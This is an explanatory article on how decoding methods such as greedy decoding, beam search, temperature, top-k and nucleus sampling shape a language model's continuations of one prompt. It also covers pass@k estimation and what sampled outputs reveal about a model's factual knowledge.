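# Continuations of one prompt under different sampling methods, and what they show about a language model's knowledge

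## How one prompt yields many continuations

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to each piece that could come next. Software around the model uses those probabilities to pick the next piece, adds it to the text, and runs the model on the result, repeating these steps until the text ends. The starting text is called the prefix, or prompt, and the text added after it is the continuation. Because the software usually picks partly by chance, one prompt can give a different continuation on every run, and the continuations may contradict one another. A model asked for the date of a treaty might give 1648 in most runs and 1684 in a few.

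Researchers disagree about what this spread of continuations shows about a model's knowledge. The spread comes from both the model's probabilities and the rule that turns them into text, and much of the disagreement depends on whether researchers distinguish between these two sources.

### From a prompt to probabilities

A language model builds text from tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. For a given prompt, the model computes a number called a logit for each token. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and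 Martin (2026) illustrate this in their draft textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Because softmax never yields exactly zero, even an absurd token has some probability at every step.

The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and everything already written. For a prompt x and a continuation of m tokens,

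P(y₁ … yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁).

The model treats each token it generates just like the prompt, so an early choice can change every later distribution. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks fast as the text gets longer. A fifty-token text in which every token had probability 0.9 has a probability of about 0.005.

A small example shows what the decoding rules do. Suppose only three tokens can follow a prompt: A with probability 0.5, B with 0.4 and C with 0.1. One more token then ends the text. After A it is A1 (0.4), A2 (0.3) or A3 (0.3); after B it is B1 (0.9) or B2 (0.1); after C it is always C1. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the probability of each of the six possible continuations, which is 0.20 for A A1, 0.15 each for A A2 and A A3, 0.36 for B B1, 0.04 for B B2 and 0.10 for C C1. Suppose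 also that the prompt is a question and C C1 is the true answer.

### Rules for choosing a token

A language model outputs only scores, and a separate decoding method uses them to output a token, as Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues explain in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023). According to Aboulalaâ, the decoding method first transforms the distribution, a step some methods skip, and then draws from the result.

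**Plain sampling** skips the transformation and draws each token at random according to its probability. On average, each continuation appears as often as its probability implies, so C C1 appears in one run out of ten. No other standard rule has this property, which is why Aboulalaâ recommends plain sampling for studying the model itself.

**Greedy decoding** involves no chance. At each step it takes

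yₜ = the token v with the largest P(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

In the example, greedy decoding selects A and then A1, a continuation with probability 0.20. B followed by B1 is nearly twice as likely, at 0.36, but greedy decoding selects A before calculating the probabilities of what comes after A or B. In principle, the same prompt always gives the same greedy text. In the lecture notes *Generation Algorithms*, Hewitt adds that this fails on large servers, where small rounding differences between runs can change the choice.

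**Beam search** aims at the continuation with the largest probability as a whole, the mode:

y = the continuation with the largest P(y₁ … yₘ | x).

Checking every continuation is infeasible with a real vocabulary, so beam search keeps only a fixed number of partial texts, the beam width. It extends each one by every possible token, keeps the most probable results and repeats. With a width of 2, it keeps A and B after the first step, compares their five extensions and ends with B B1. With a width of 1, it is greedy decoding. Neither width is guaranteed to find the most probable continuation, which in open-ended writing tends to be dull or repetitive. Both methods select from the model's distribution without changing it.

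**Temperature** alters the distribution before the draw. Writing P(v) for the model's probability of token v at the current step and q(v) for the altered one,

q(v) = P(v)^(1/T) / Σ P(u)^(1/T),

where the sum runs over every token u. Dividing all the logits by T before the softmax has the same effect. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, lower values sharpen the distribution and higher ones flatten it. At T = 0.5 the formula squares each probability and rescales, so that 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.595, 0.381 and 0.024. C falls from one draw in ten to one in 42. At T = 2 it rises to 0.19. As Hewitt notes, temperature sets no probability to zero. It also works token by token, so as T approaches zero the output settles on A A1, the greedy text, and never on the likelier B B1.

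**Top-k sampling** does set probabilities to zero. It keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales them:

q(v) = P(v) / Z if v is among the k most probable tokens, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability of the tokens it keeps. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used the method with k = 10 to write stories, because sampling from the full distribution sometimes brought in very unlikely words. In the example, k = 2 leaves A at 0.56 and B at 0.44, and C is gone.

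**Nucleus sampling**, or top-p sampling, uses the same formula but keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues proposed it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) because no single k suits every context. After "The capital of France is", one token holds nearly all the probability, so a fixed k includes bad candidates. After the opening words of a story, hundreds of tokens may be reasonable, and the same k excludes good ones. With p = 0.8, A alone falls short but A and B together reach 0.9, so C is excluded. At the next step, the rule keeps all three tokens after A but only B1 after B. With p = 0.95, C would have been kept at the first step.

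Deployed systems often combine these rules, usually in the order temperature, top-k, top-p. The combination can remove an option that each rule alone would keep. For example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the combined probability of A and B to 0.976, so a top-p threshold of 0.95 then removes C.

| Rule | A A1 | A A2 | A A3 | B B1 | B B2 | C C1 | Chance of C C1 in 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
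| Plain sampling | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.38 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beam search, width 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

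(In the top-k row A2 and A3 tie for second place, and the table keeps A2.)

The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the same in every row. But someone who saw only the texts from the last four rows would have no sign that the model assigns the true answer a 10% probability.

Something like this probably happened with an early version of ChatGPT. Ippolito and colleagues asked it 115 times to report the roll of a twenty-sided die and got only 14 of the 20 numbers. With a fair die, the chance of never rolling a given number in 115 rolls is about 0.3%. They estimated that the system used nucleus sampling with p near 0.8, but they could not inspect it and acknowledge that the model's own distribution may have been uneven.

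### Measuring an answer's probability

The last column of the table comes from a short formula. If one draw gives a certain answer with probability p (here the answer's probability, not the nucleus threshold), then n independent draws all miss it with probability (1−p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1−p)^n.

For C C1 under plain sampling, the chance of seeing the answer at least once in 20 draws is 1 − 0.9^20, or 0.88. Reaching a 95% chance takes 29 draws under plain sampling and 125 at temperature 0.5. If the decoding rule sets p, the answer's probability on each draw, to zero, the answer will never appear.

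We can compute p without waiting for the model to generate the answer. In training, the model receives the correct text up to each position, whatever it would have predicted itself, and the training program records the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. Jurafsky and Martin give the standard name for this, teacher forcing. The same operation can measure p in a finished model. Given the prompt followed by C C1, the model assigns those two tokens probabilities of 0.1 and 1.0, which multiply to 0.10. Because the model generates nothing, the result doesn't depend on the decoding rule and is 0.10 even for a system that always decodes greedily.

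Teacher forcing, however, measures the probability of only one exact string. "1648", "In 1648" and "The year was 1648" are different continuations that give the same answer, and the probability of that answer is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. When there are too many wordings to list, as with computer programs, it is more practical to draw samples and grade them.

The usual score for that is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 small programming problems with automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with at least one of 100 samples. The probability that a single sample passed varied widely between problems, and was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for three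 printed in the paper. By the formula above, 100 samples would include a solution to the hardest of these about 39% of the time.

When p is known, pass@k is exactly 1 − (1−p)^k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes it this way for an image classifier, which outputs a probability for each label. Otherwise one has to estimate pass@k, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. For example, C C1 has probability 0.1, so the true value for k = 2 is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. With two draws, there is a 0.81 probability that neither is C C1, which makes the estimate 0. There is a 0.18 probability that exactly one is, which makes the observed rate 0.5 and the estimate 0.75. There is a 0.01 probability that both are, which makes the estimate 1. The average estimate is 0.145.

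Chen and colleagues avoid this by drawing n samples, with n at least as large as k, counting the c correct ones, and computing

pass@k = 1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k),

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. In the case just described the estimate is 1 whenever either draw succeeds, which happens with probability 0.19, so the average is right. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof for the general case: every group of k samples is itself a fair trial of k draws, and the formula averages over all the groups. The same paper proves that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k. With n equal to k the formula is unbiased but very noisy, since it can only return 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100. Later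 work follows the same practice, and simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirm the bias of the obvious method.

A benchmark reports the average of pass@k over its problems, and quite different models can have the same average. A model that gets every problem right half the time has a pass@1 of 0.5 and a pass@10 of 0.999. A model that always solves half the problems and never the rest also has a pass@1 of 0.5, but its pass@10 is still 0.5.

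The score also depends on both the model and the decoding rule. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, because more varied samples are more likely to include a correct one. Pass@k also relies on something outside the model to recognize the correct sample. A version of Codex with further training on standalone functions produced a working program within 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, it worked for 44.5% of them.

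### Base models and chat models

Training changes the distribution, which no decoding rule can do. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, as an exam paper would. Instruction tuning then trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of continuations, one marked as better, usually by people, to train the model to produce the better kind. These two stages produce a chat model, whose probabilities for the same prompt may be very different from the base model's.

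The prompt is also rarely the same. Chat software places the user's words inside a longer text, with markers that separate the speakers and a system prompt that sets the model's role. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the model receives an instruction to be a helpful and knowledgeable assistant and to answer concisely, followed by a question about the capital of France. The published system prompt of one commercial model, Claude Opus 4, was 1,700 words long. Chat users therefore see continuations of a text they only partly wrote.

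Many current chat models also write out a stretch of reasoning before they answer. The probability of an answer a is then a sum over every reasoning text r that the model might produce first:

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r).

The probability that a reasoning model gives a particular answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, which nobody can compute in full. Teacher forcing the answer straight after the prompt gives only the probability of answering without reasoning. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* calculates the probability exactly for an image classifier, which is possible because the classifier has no reasoning step. For a reasoning model, one mostly has to estimate it by drawing samples and counting how many give that answer.

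Companies also restrict the other tools. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.8 state that a request with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error, as it did on Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *migration guide* lists the same restriction for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, users of those models cannot switch off the reasoning or supply the opening words of the answer. In the example, they cannot write C themselves and see whether C1 follows. Developers on an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, report an error message saying that token log-probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, though one of them still obtained some from GPT-5.1. An experimenter who wants to change the decoding rule freely or read probabilities directly will often need a model with downloadable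 weights.

### Does the model know the answer?

Suppose C C1 is the true answer in the earlier example of the small model. Plain sampling produces it one time in ten, and greedy decoding never does. What do these continuations show about whether the model knows the answer?

One view is that a model knows what it says consistently across repeated samples and rewordings of the prompt, so an answer with a probability of 0.10 does not count as knowledge. A second view is that knowledge lies in the whole distribution of possible continuations, where C C1 has a probability of 0.10 even if a given decoding rule never produces it. A third is that models contain facts they seldom or never write, so researchers have to look for them in the model's internal activations as well as in its text. A fourth is that a continuation follows a role or text pattern that the prompt sets up, so C C1 may be rare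 only because the prompt resembles texts in which people write A or B.

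## Why decoding rules produce different texts

In the toy model with six continuations, a decoding rule could change which answers appeared without changing the probabilities. Real continuations run to hundreds of tokens, so two rules that differ on one early token can produce quite different texts. How often this happens also depends on the model, because the rules can only choose different tokens where the model spreads its probability over several.

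### The most probable text is often poor text

One might expect a good model's most probable continuation to be its best one. In 2019 Holtzman and colleagues showed that this was badly wrong for GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters. They took the openings of web documents, each up to 40 tokens long, and had the model continue them for up to 200 tokens, producing 5,000 passages per decoding rule. They then measured how probable each text was under the model itself, using perplexity:

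perplexity = exp(−(1/m) × Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)),

where the sum runs over the m tokens of the text. Perplexity is one divided by the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token, so a lower number means more probable text. They also counted the texts that ended in a loop, with the same phrase at least three times at the end.

| Text | Perplexity | Typical token probability | Texts ending in a loop |
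|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.08 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.67 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 0.68 | 28.94% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 0.29 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.15 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.08 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.04 | 0.22% |

Beam search had already found text far more probable than anything people write, so a better search would not have helped. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, and so keep choosing less predictable, more informative words.

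The model and the decoding rule together cause the loops. For nearly all the phrases that Holtzman and colleagues tried, including random ones, each repetition raised the probability of another. This pattern is probably sensible to learn from web text, where a line that has appeared three times may well belong to a chorus or a form. Under greedy decoding, however, the repetitions come from the model's own output. Suppose a loop is ten tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.9. Plain sampling completes a round with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so it usually leaves the loop. Greedy decoding completes every round because each token is the most probable. The repetitions raise the probabilities further, and once they reach 0.99, even plain sampling would complete the next round about nine times in ten.

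Plain sampling, by contrast, produced texts that were less probable than human ones and often incoherent. One continuation of a news story about stranded whales included the invented word "umidauda". The cause is the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability. Once the model samples one of them, all the text that follows depends on it. If the tail adds up to 3% at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes for illustration, a text has an even chance of containing a tail token within 23 tokens and is almost certain to contain one within 500.

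Top-k and nucleus sampling discard the least likely tokens. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) gave a theoretical reason why this works. They proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution, which the model approximates. But a threshold can also discard tokens that belong in the text, as it did with the true answer in the toy model.

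The most probable text is also unusual for a purely statistical reason. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, with a combined probability of 0.13. A typical result has around ten tails. Similarly, a typical sample from a language model contains many tokens that were not the most probable choice.

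### Empty translations

Translation seemed better suited to search because the source sentence limits what the output can be. Beam search was the standard method and worked well. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, examined what would happen if the search were perfect. Adding a token never raises a text's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one. This let it find the mode exactly, though too slowly for practical use.

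"On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors: Cat Got Your Tongue?" reports an exact search for the most probable translation of each of 2,169 English sentences under a standard English–German model. For 51.8% of the sentences, that translation was the empty string. Beam search with a width of 10 missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, but it scored much higher than exact search on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of overlap with human translations. Beam search scored 30.3, greedy decoding 29.3 and exact search 2.1.

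An empty string can be more probable than a good translation because each added token lowers the probability of the whole text. If each token of a good 20-token translation has a probability of 0.7, the translation has a probability of about 0.0008. A model that assigns a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately will rank the empty string higher. This effect should be stronger for longer sentences, and Stahlberg and Byrne found that the model's most probable output was empty for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were still less than half as long. They concluded that the models do not properly account for whether a translation conveys the source's meaning, and that search errors had been hiding this flaw in translation systems.

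In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) instead blamed searching for the most probable translation. They drew 1,000 plain samples per sentence from models translating between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. Between 3% and 33% of the sentences had at least one empty sample, depending on the language pair and the text. Those sentences had an average of 1.2 empty samples per 1,000. The beam search output was often rare too. For Nepali and Sinhala text from outside the training domain, it appeared among the samples for fewer than 9% of the sentences. The samples matched human translations in length and word use better than the beam search output, which was usually too short.

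A single sample was still a worse translation than the beam search output. Eikema and Aziz therefore tested a rule called minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws 30 samples and picks the one most similar on average to the rest. An empty string resembles none of the other samples, so the rule doesn't pick it. On the test sets, this rule scored 28.8 on METEOR, another measure of agreement with human translations, against 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for a single sample. Beam search scored higher on the German test sets, 37.1 to 34.4.

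These two positions can be combined. An empty string is a wrong translation of any sentence, so giving it even a probability of one in a thousand is an error in the model. But the error is small, and empty strings make up half of all outputs only when the decoder searches for the mode. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) similarly agrees that one should judge the whole distribution, but still asks what causes bad modes and whether searching for the mode can be useful despite them.

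According to Aboulalaâ, conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026. A model's most probable text can be something it would almost never produce by plain sampling, which matters to anyone studying what the model has learned.

### Tokens that settle the rest

Two continuations of one prompt may share dozens of tokens and then diverge because they differ at a single token. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for these forking tokens in the answers of GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. They took a greedy answer to a question and, at each position in it, listed the tokens with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them. They put each of these tokens into the text and sampled 30 continuations from there. A second model extracted the final answer from each continuation. They weighted those answers by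 probability to estimate how likely each final answer was at that point in the text. Doing this at every position took about a million tokens per question. They then used a statistical test to identify the positions where the likely answers changed abruptly.

One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens of the greedy text, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34, the name Mia Sara appeared. She has the same birthday but is five years older. After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. The most likely answer had a probability of about 40% at the start and nearly 100% at the end, so someone who checked only the final token would have concluded that the model was certain.

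In one physics question, the continuations diverged at the first digit of the answer. The token 9 had a probability of 54% and led to the wrong answer, 9.8 m/s². The token 8, which began the correct answer, 8.9 m/s², had a probability of 29%. Plain sampling would choose 8 about three times in ten, but greedy decoding and nucleus sampling with p = 0.5 would never choose it. In one word problem, the most likely final answer depended on a seemingly minor choice between opening a parenthesis and writing "by". A single token of this kind can also stop greedy decoding from reproducing a memorised passage.

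Forks were common in some tasks and rare or absent in others. Bigelow and colleagues found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of four names, 43% of answers to exam questions, 27% of answers to school mathematics problems, 7% of short stories and none of the answers to a simple puzzle about coin flips. They analysed about 30 examples per task, so these percentages are rough.

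The estimates were also noisy from one token to the next. With 30 continuations, an estimate of a true share of 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the estimates vary even if nothing in the model changes. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used at least 200 continuations per token on two open models with 8 billion parameters. The noise shrank at almost exactly the rate that sampling theory predicts, leaving smooth curves with a few sharp changes. That these forks remained after most of the noise disappeared strengthens the case for forking tokens, though the new experiments covered only multiple-choice questions.

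### Prompts with two readings

Some prompts can be read in two ways. "The employees understood the contract" can continue with "very well", which makes the contract the thing they understood, or with "would be changed very soon", which makes it the subject of a new clause. Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, took 20 prompts of this type from a psychology experiment. They sampled 100 continuations of each from two models, the small version of GPT-2 and an LSTM (an older kind of network), and used a parser to determine which reading each continuation followed.

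Under plain sampling, 27% of the GPT-2 continuations and 19% of the LSTM continuations used the new-clause reading. Rules that favour probable tokens made this rarer reading even less common. The shares fell to 22% and 15% with nucleus sampling at p = 0.6, and to 25% and 10% with beam search.

Beam search gave the new-clause reading in 25% of GPT-2's continuations, compared with 27% under sampling. With only 20 prompts, that difference is far too small to mean anything. Beam search returns only one continuation per prompt, so 25% means that five of the 20 prompts got the new-clause reading. Sampling usually gave both readings of the same prompt, in different proportions. A reader who saw only the beam search output would see the preferred reading of each prompt but would not know that there was another.

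The spread of readings reflected the wording of the prompt. When Aina and Linzen added the word "that", as in "The employees understood that the contract", nearly all continuations used the new-clause reading. The models handled other ambiguities less well. After prompts such as "Once the child played the piano was", about a quarter of the GPT-2 continuations mixed two sentence structures, as in "Once the child played the piano was ours, it was somewhat expected." The first reading, in which the child played the piano, seems to have influenced these continuations even though the word "was" had ruled it out.

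### When a model runs out of facts

A decoding rule can also change how a model fails. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) wrote 95 prompts that asked for more facts than exist. One prompt introduced a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. The researchers classified every item a model wrote as correct, invented or repeated.

Under greedy decoding, Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, almost always wrote correct items first, then invented ones, then repeats. Raising the temperature led to fewer repeats and more inventions, but also removed some correct items. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that this loss occurs because greedy decoding always writes a correct item whose first token has a probability of 0.51, while sampling skips it about half the time. Nucleus sampling and the other models they tested showed the same trend.

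None of these rules can produce a sixth correct colour. Once the correct items run out, greedy decoding eventually enters the repetition loop. Random sampling probably avoids the loop by drawing from the many wrong answers that share the remaining probability. The resulting list of different colours looks better informed than the word "blue" ten times, but it contains no more knowledge, and its false items are harder to notice than repeated ones.

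Ivgi and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed the number 25 from the prompts, which suggests that asking for 25 items did not force the models to fail. From smaller to larger Pythia models, the average number of repeats fell from 16.4 to 9.7, while the number of inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2. When told to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all the chat models invented more. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

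### Chat training narrows the choice

The GPT-2 and Pythia results came from base models. Chat training leaves far fewer likely continuations for a decoding rule to choose between. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, the effective number of tokens available at each step. It comes from entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

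B = exp(H / N),

where H is the entropy of the whole continuation and N is its length in tokens. For a single step, H is −Σ P(v) log P(v). In the toy model, the first step has probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94 and a branching factor of 2.6. The choice is about as open as one between 2.6 equally likely tokens.

Yang and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Meta's open Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on exam questions, news articles, stories and other tasks, sampling 50 continuations per prompt. Chat training divided the branching factor by two to five overall, and in some cases reduced it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of the text. If those last two values held for ten tokens, the base model would have about 62 billion effective openings and the chat model about six. Chat training leaves little for top-k or nucleus sampling to remove, which helps explain why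 changing the decoding rule often has little effect on a chat model.

The branching factor also tends to fall as a text gets longer, in both base and chat models. Yang and colleagues argue that this makes answers that follow long reasoning more stable. But an answer can be almost certain given the reasoning before it and still change from run to run if that reasoning forks at an earlier token.

It is less clear whether chat training removes the other continuations or only makes them hard to reach. Yang and colleagues found that a base model's branching factor also drops quickly when its text opens with a few words typical of a chat model, such as "Sure". They take this to suggest that the base model already had these narrow ranges of continuations and that chat training mostly steers text toward them. The inference is reasonable, but a similar branching factor does not prove that the two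 models write the same things.

Different chat models also converge on similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and sampled 50 answers from each. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver, with the river more common. Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is the only reasonable one, because similar training could also produce that agreement.

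Small differences in decoding matter less for such models, but a high enough temperature can still ruin their output. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested 13 open chat models with up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics problems and harder multiple-choice questions. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six produced more texts that hit the length limit or never stated an answer, rather than choosing more wrong answers, as one would expect if tokens sampled from the tail disrupt long texts.

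Cutting off the tail restored most of the lost accuracy. At a temperature of 1.3, the best truncation rule for each of four fragile models brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, truncation did not clearly improve the models that had held up. La Rosa used only 50 questions per task, so a gain of up to nine points remains possible. Still, many recent chat models seem to need truncation only at temperatures above 1, whereas GPT-2 needed it at 1.

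Chat training also affects this fragility. Llama-3.1-8B and Hermes-3-8B share a base model and differ only in their later training, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points and Hermes-3-8B lost 19.

### Different texts at temperature zero

Software usually treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to decode greedily, but rounding differences on large servers can still make the output vary considerably. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

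Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 from the first sum, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model computes each logit from a very large number of additions, and different orders give slightly different logits. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost tied for the highest logit, it can change which one ranks first, and the texts differ from that point on.

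A server groups requests from different users into batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so a user's text can depend on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had instead blamed the graphics chips, which run thousands of calculations in parallel and may finish them in a varying order, but He showed that this was not the main problem, since the usual calculations give identical results when the whole workload is identical. When He replaced the relevant routines with versions that keep the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, although the system ran more slowly.

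Both birthplaces were true, so this fork changed the wording but not the fact. A near tie between a true and a false answer could flip the same way. The choice of software can also affect test results. La Rosa cites Masoudian and colleagues (2026), who ran three models through five software frameworks on six benchmarks and found that scores differed between frameworks even under greedy decoding.

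## The view that a model knows what it says reliably

Many researchers say that a language model knows a fact only if it gives that fact nearly every time. They hold models to the same standard as people, since few would say that someone knows the capital of Australia if they name Canberra four times and Sydney six times.

One argument for this standard concerns the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws. The seed is unrelated to any fact about the world, so if changing it turns a right answer into a wrong one, the model was right partly by luck. In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) likewise argue that a model has not stored a fact robustly if its correct answer becomes wrong as the temperature rises.

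Another argument, a practical one, is that most users read only one continuation per question. If a chatbot gives the correct drug dose in one draw out of ten, someone who asks once will probably not get it. Requiring reliability also rules out answers that turn up only because someone drew a great many samples.

### From blanks to closed-book questions

The usual tests of factual knowledge ask a model for one answer and compare it with the correct one. Early ones were cloze tests, in which the model fills in the blank in a sentence such as "Person X was born in ___". LAMA, a collection of cloze tests that Petroni and colleagues released in 2019, ranked possible words by the probability the model gave them. The model got credit when the right word ranked first, which amounts to greedy decoding of a single token.

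Closed-book question answering replaced the blank with a question. The model answers without documents or a search engine, so a correct answer has to come from its parameters. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer used this format in 2020 to study how much knowledge a model's parameters can hold. Researchers often build these tests from older question sets, such as SQuAD, by leaving out the passages that contained the answers.

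*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ElephantBench, a closed-book test of 1,094 questions about obscure details on which sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. A response counts as complete recall if it gives both accounts and nothing that contradicts them, as partial recall if it gives only one, and otherwise as failed recall. The best of 32 models, Kimi-K3, reached complete recall on 52.4% of the questions and partial recall on 45.3%. A test with a single accepted answer could have marked many of the partial responses as fully correct. A model can therefore give the same answer every time and still leave out one of the two accounts.

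These tests used different decoding settings. Pan and colleagues mostly followed the recommended settings for each model. They list a temperature of 1 with top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 for the Qwen models, 0.6 with top-p 0.95 for the OLMo models, and 0 for models accessed through a company's API. Claude Opus 4.8 was presumably an exception, since Anthropic's API accepts only the default temperature. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) used greedy decoding for its main results on questions about supplied documents.

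A single greedy answer cannot show whether a model is reliable, because greedy decoding repeats a guess as consistently as a known fact. If a model gives 1648 a probability of 0.34 and two other years 0.33 each, it will write 1648 on every run, apart from rounding effects. A score at temperature zero is evidence of reliability only if the model also gives the same answers under sampling.

### Long texts from older models

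The choice of decoding rule made a large difference to factual accuracy in a 2022 study, *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*. Lee, Ping and colleagues had base models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters continue short statements, then compared the named entities in each continuation (people, places, dates and so on) with those in the Wikipedia article on the subject. Their error rate is the share of entities that do not appear in the article. The table gives results for factually correct prompts.

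| Model and decoding rule | Entity errors | Texts ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 126 million parameters, greedy | 48.6% | 59.1% |
| 126 million, nucleus p = 0.9 | 63.7% | 0.6% |
| 1.3 billion, greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% |
| 1.3 billion, nucleus p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% |
| 1.3 billion, factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 7.1% |
| 530 billion, greedy | 20.9% | 15.9% |
| 530 billion, nucleus p = 0.9 | 33.3% | 0.1% |

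At all five model sizes, nucleus sampling had an error rate 12 to 15 percentage points higher than greedy decoding. The error rate is an imperfect measure, because a name missing from one article may still be correct, and a text stuck in a loop makes few new claims that could be wrong. But it agreed fairly well with human judgement. When one of the researchers checked 200 continuations by hand, the correlation between factual accuracy and the error rate was −0.77.

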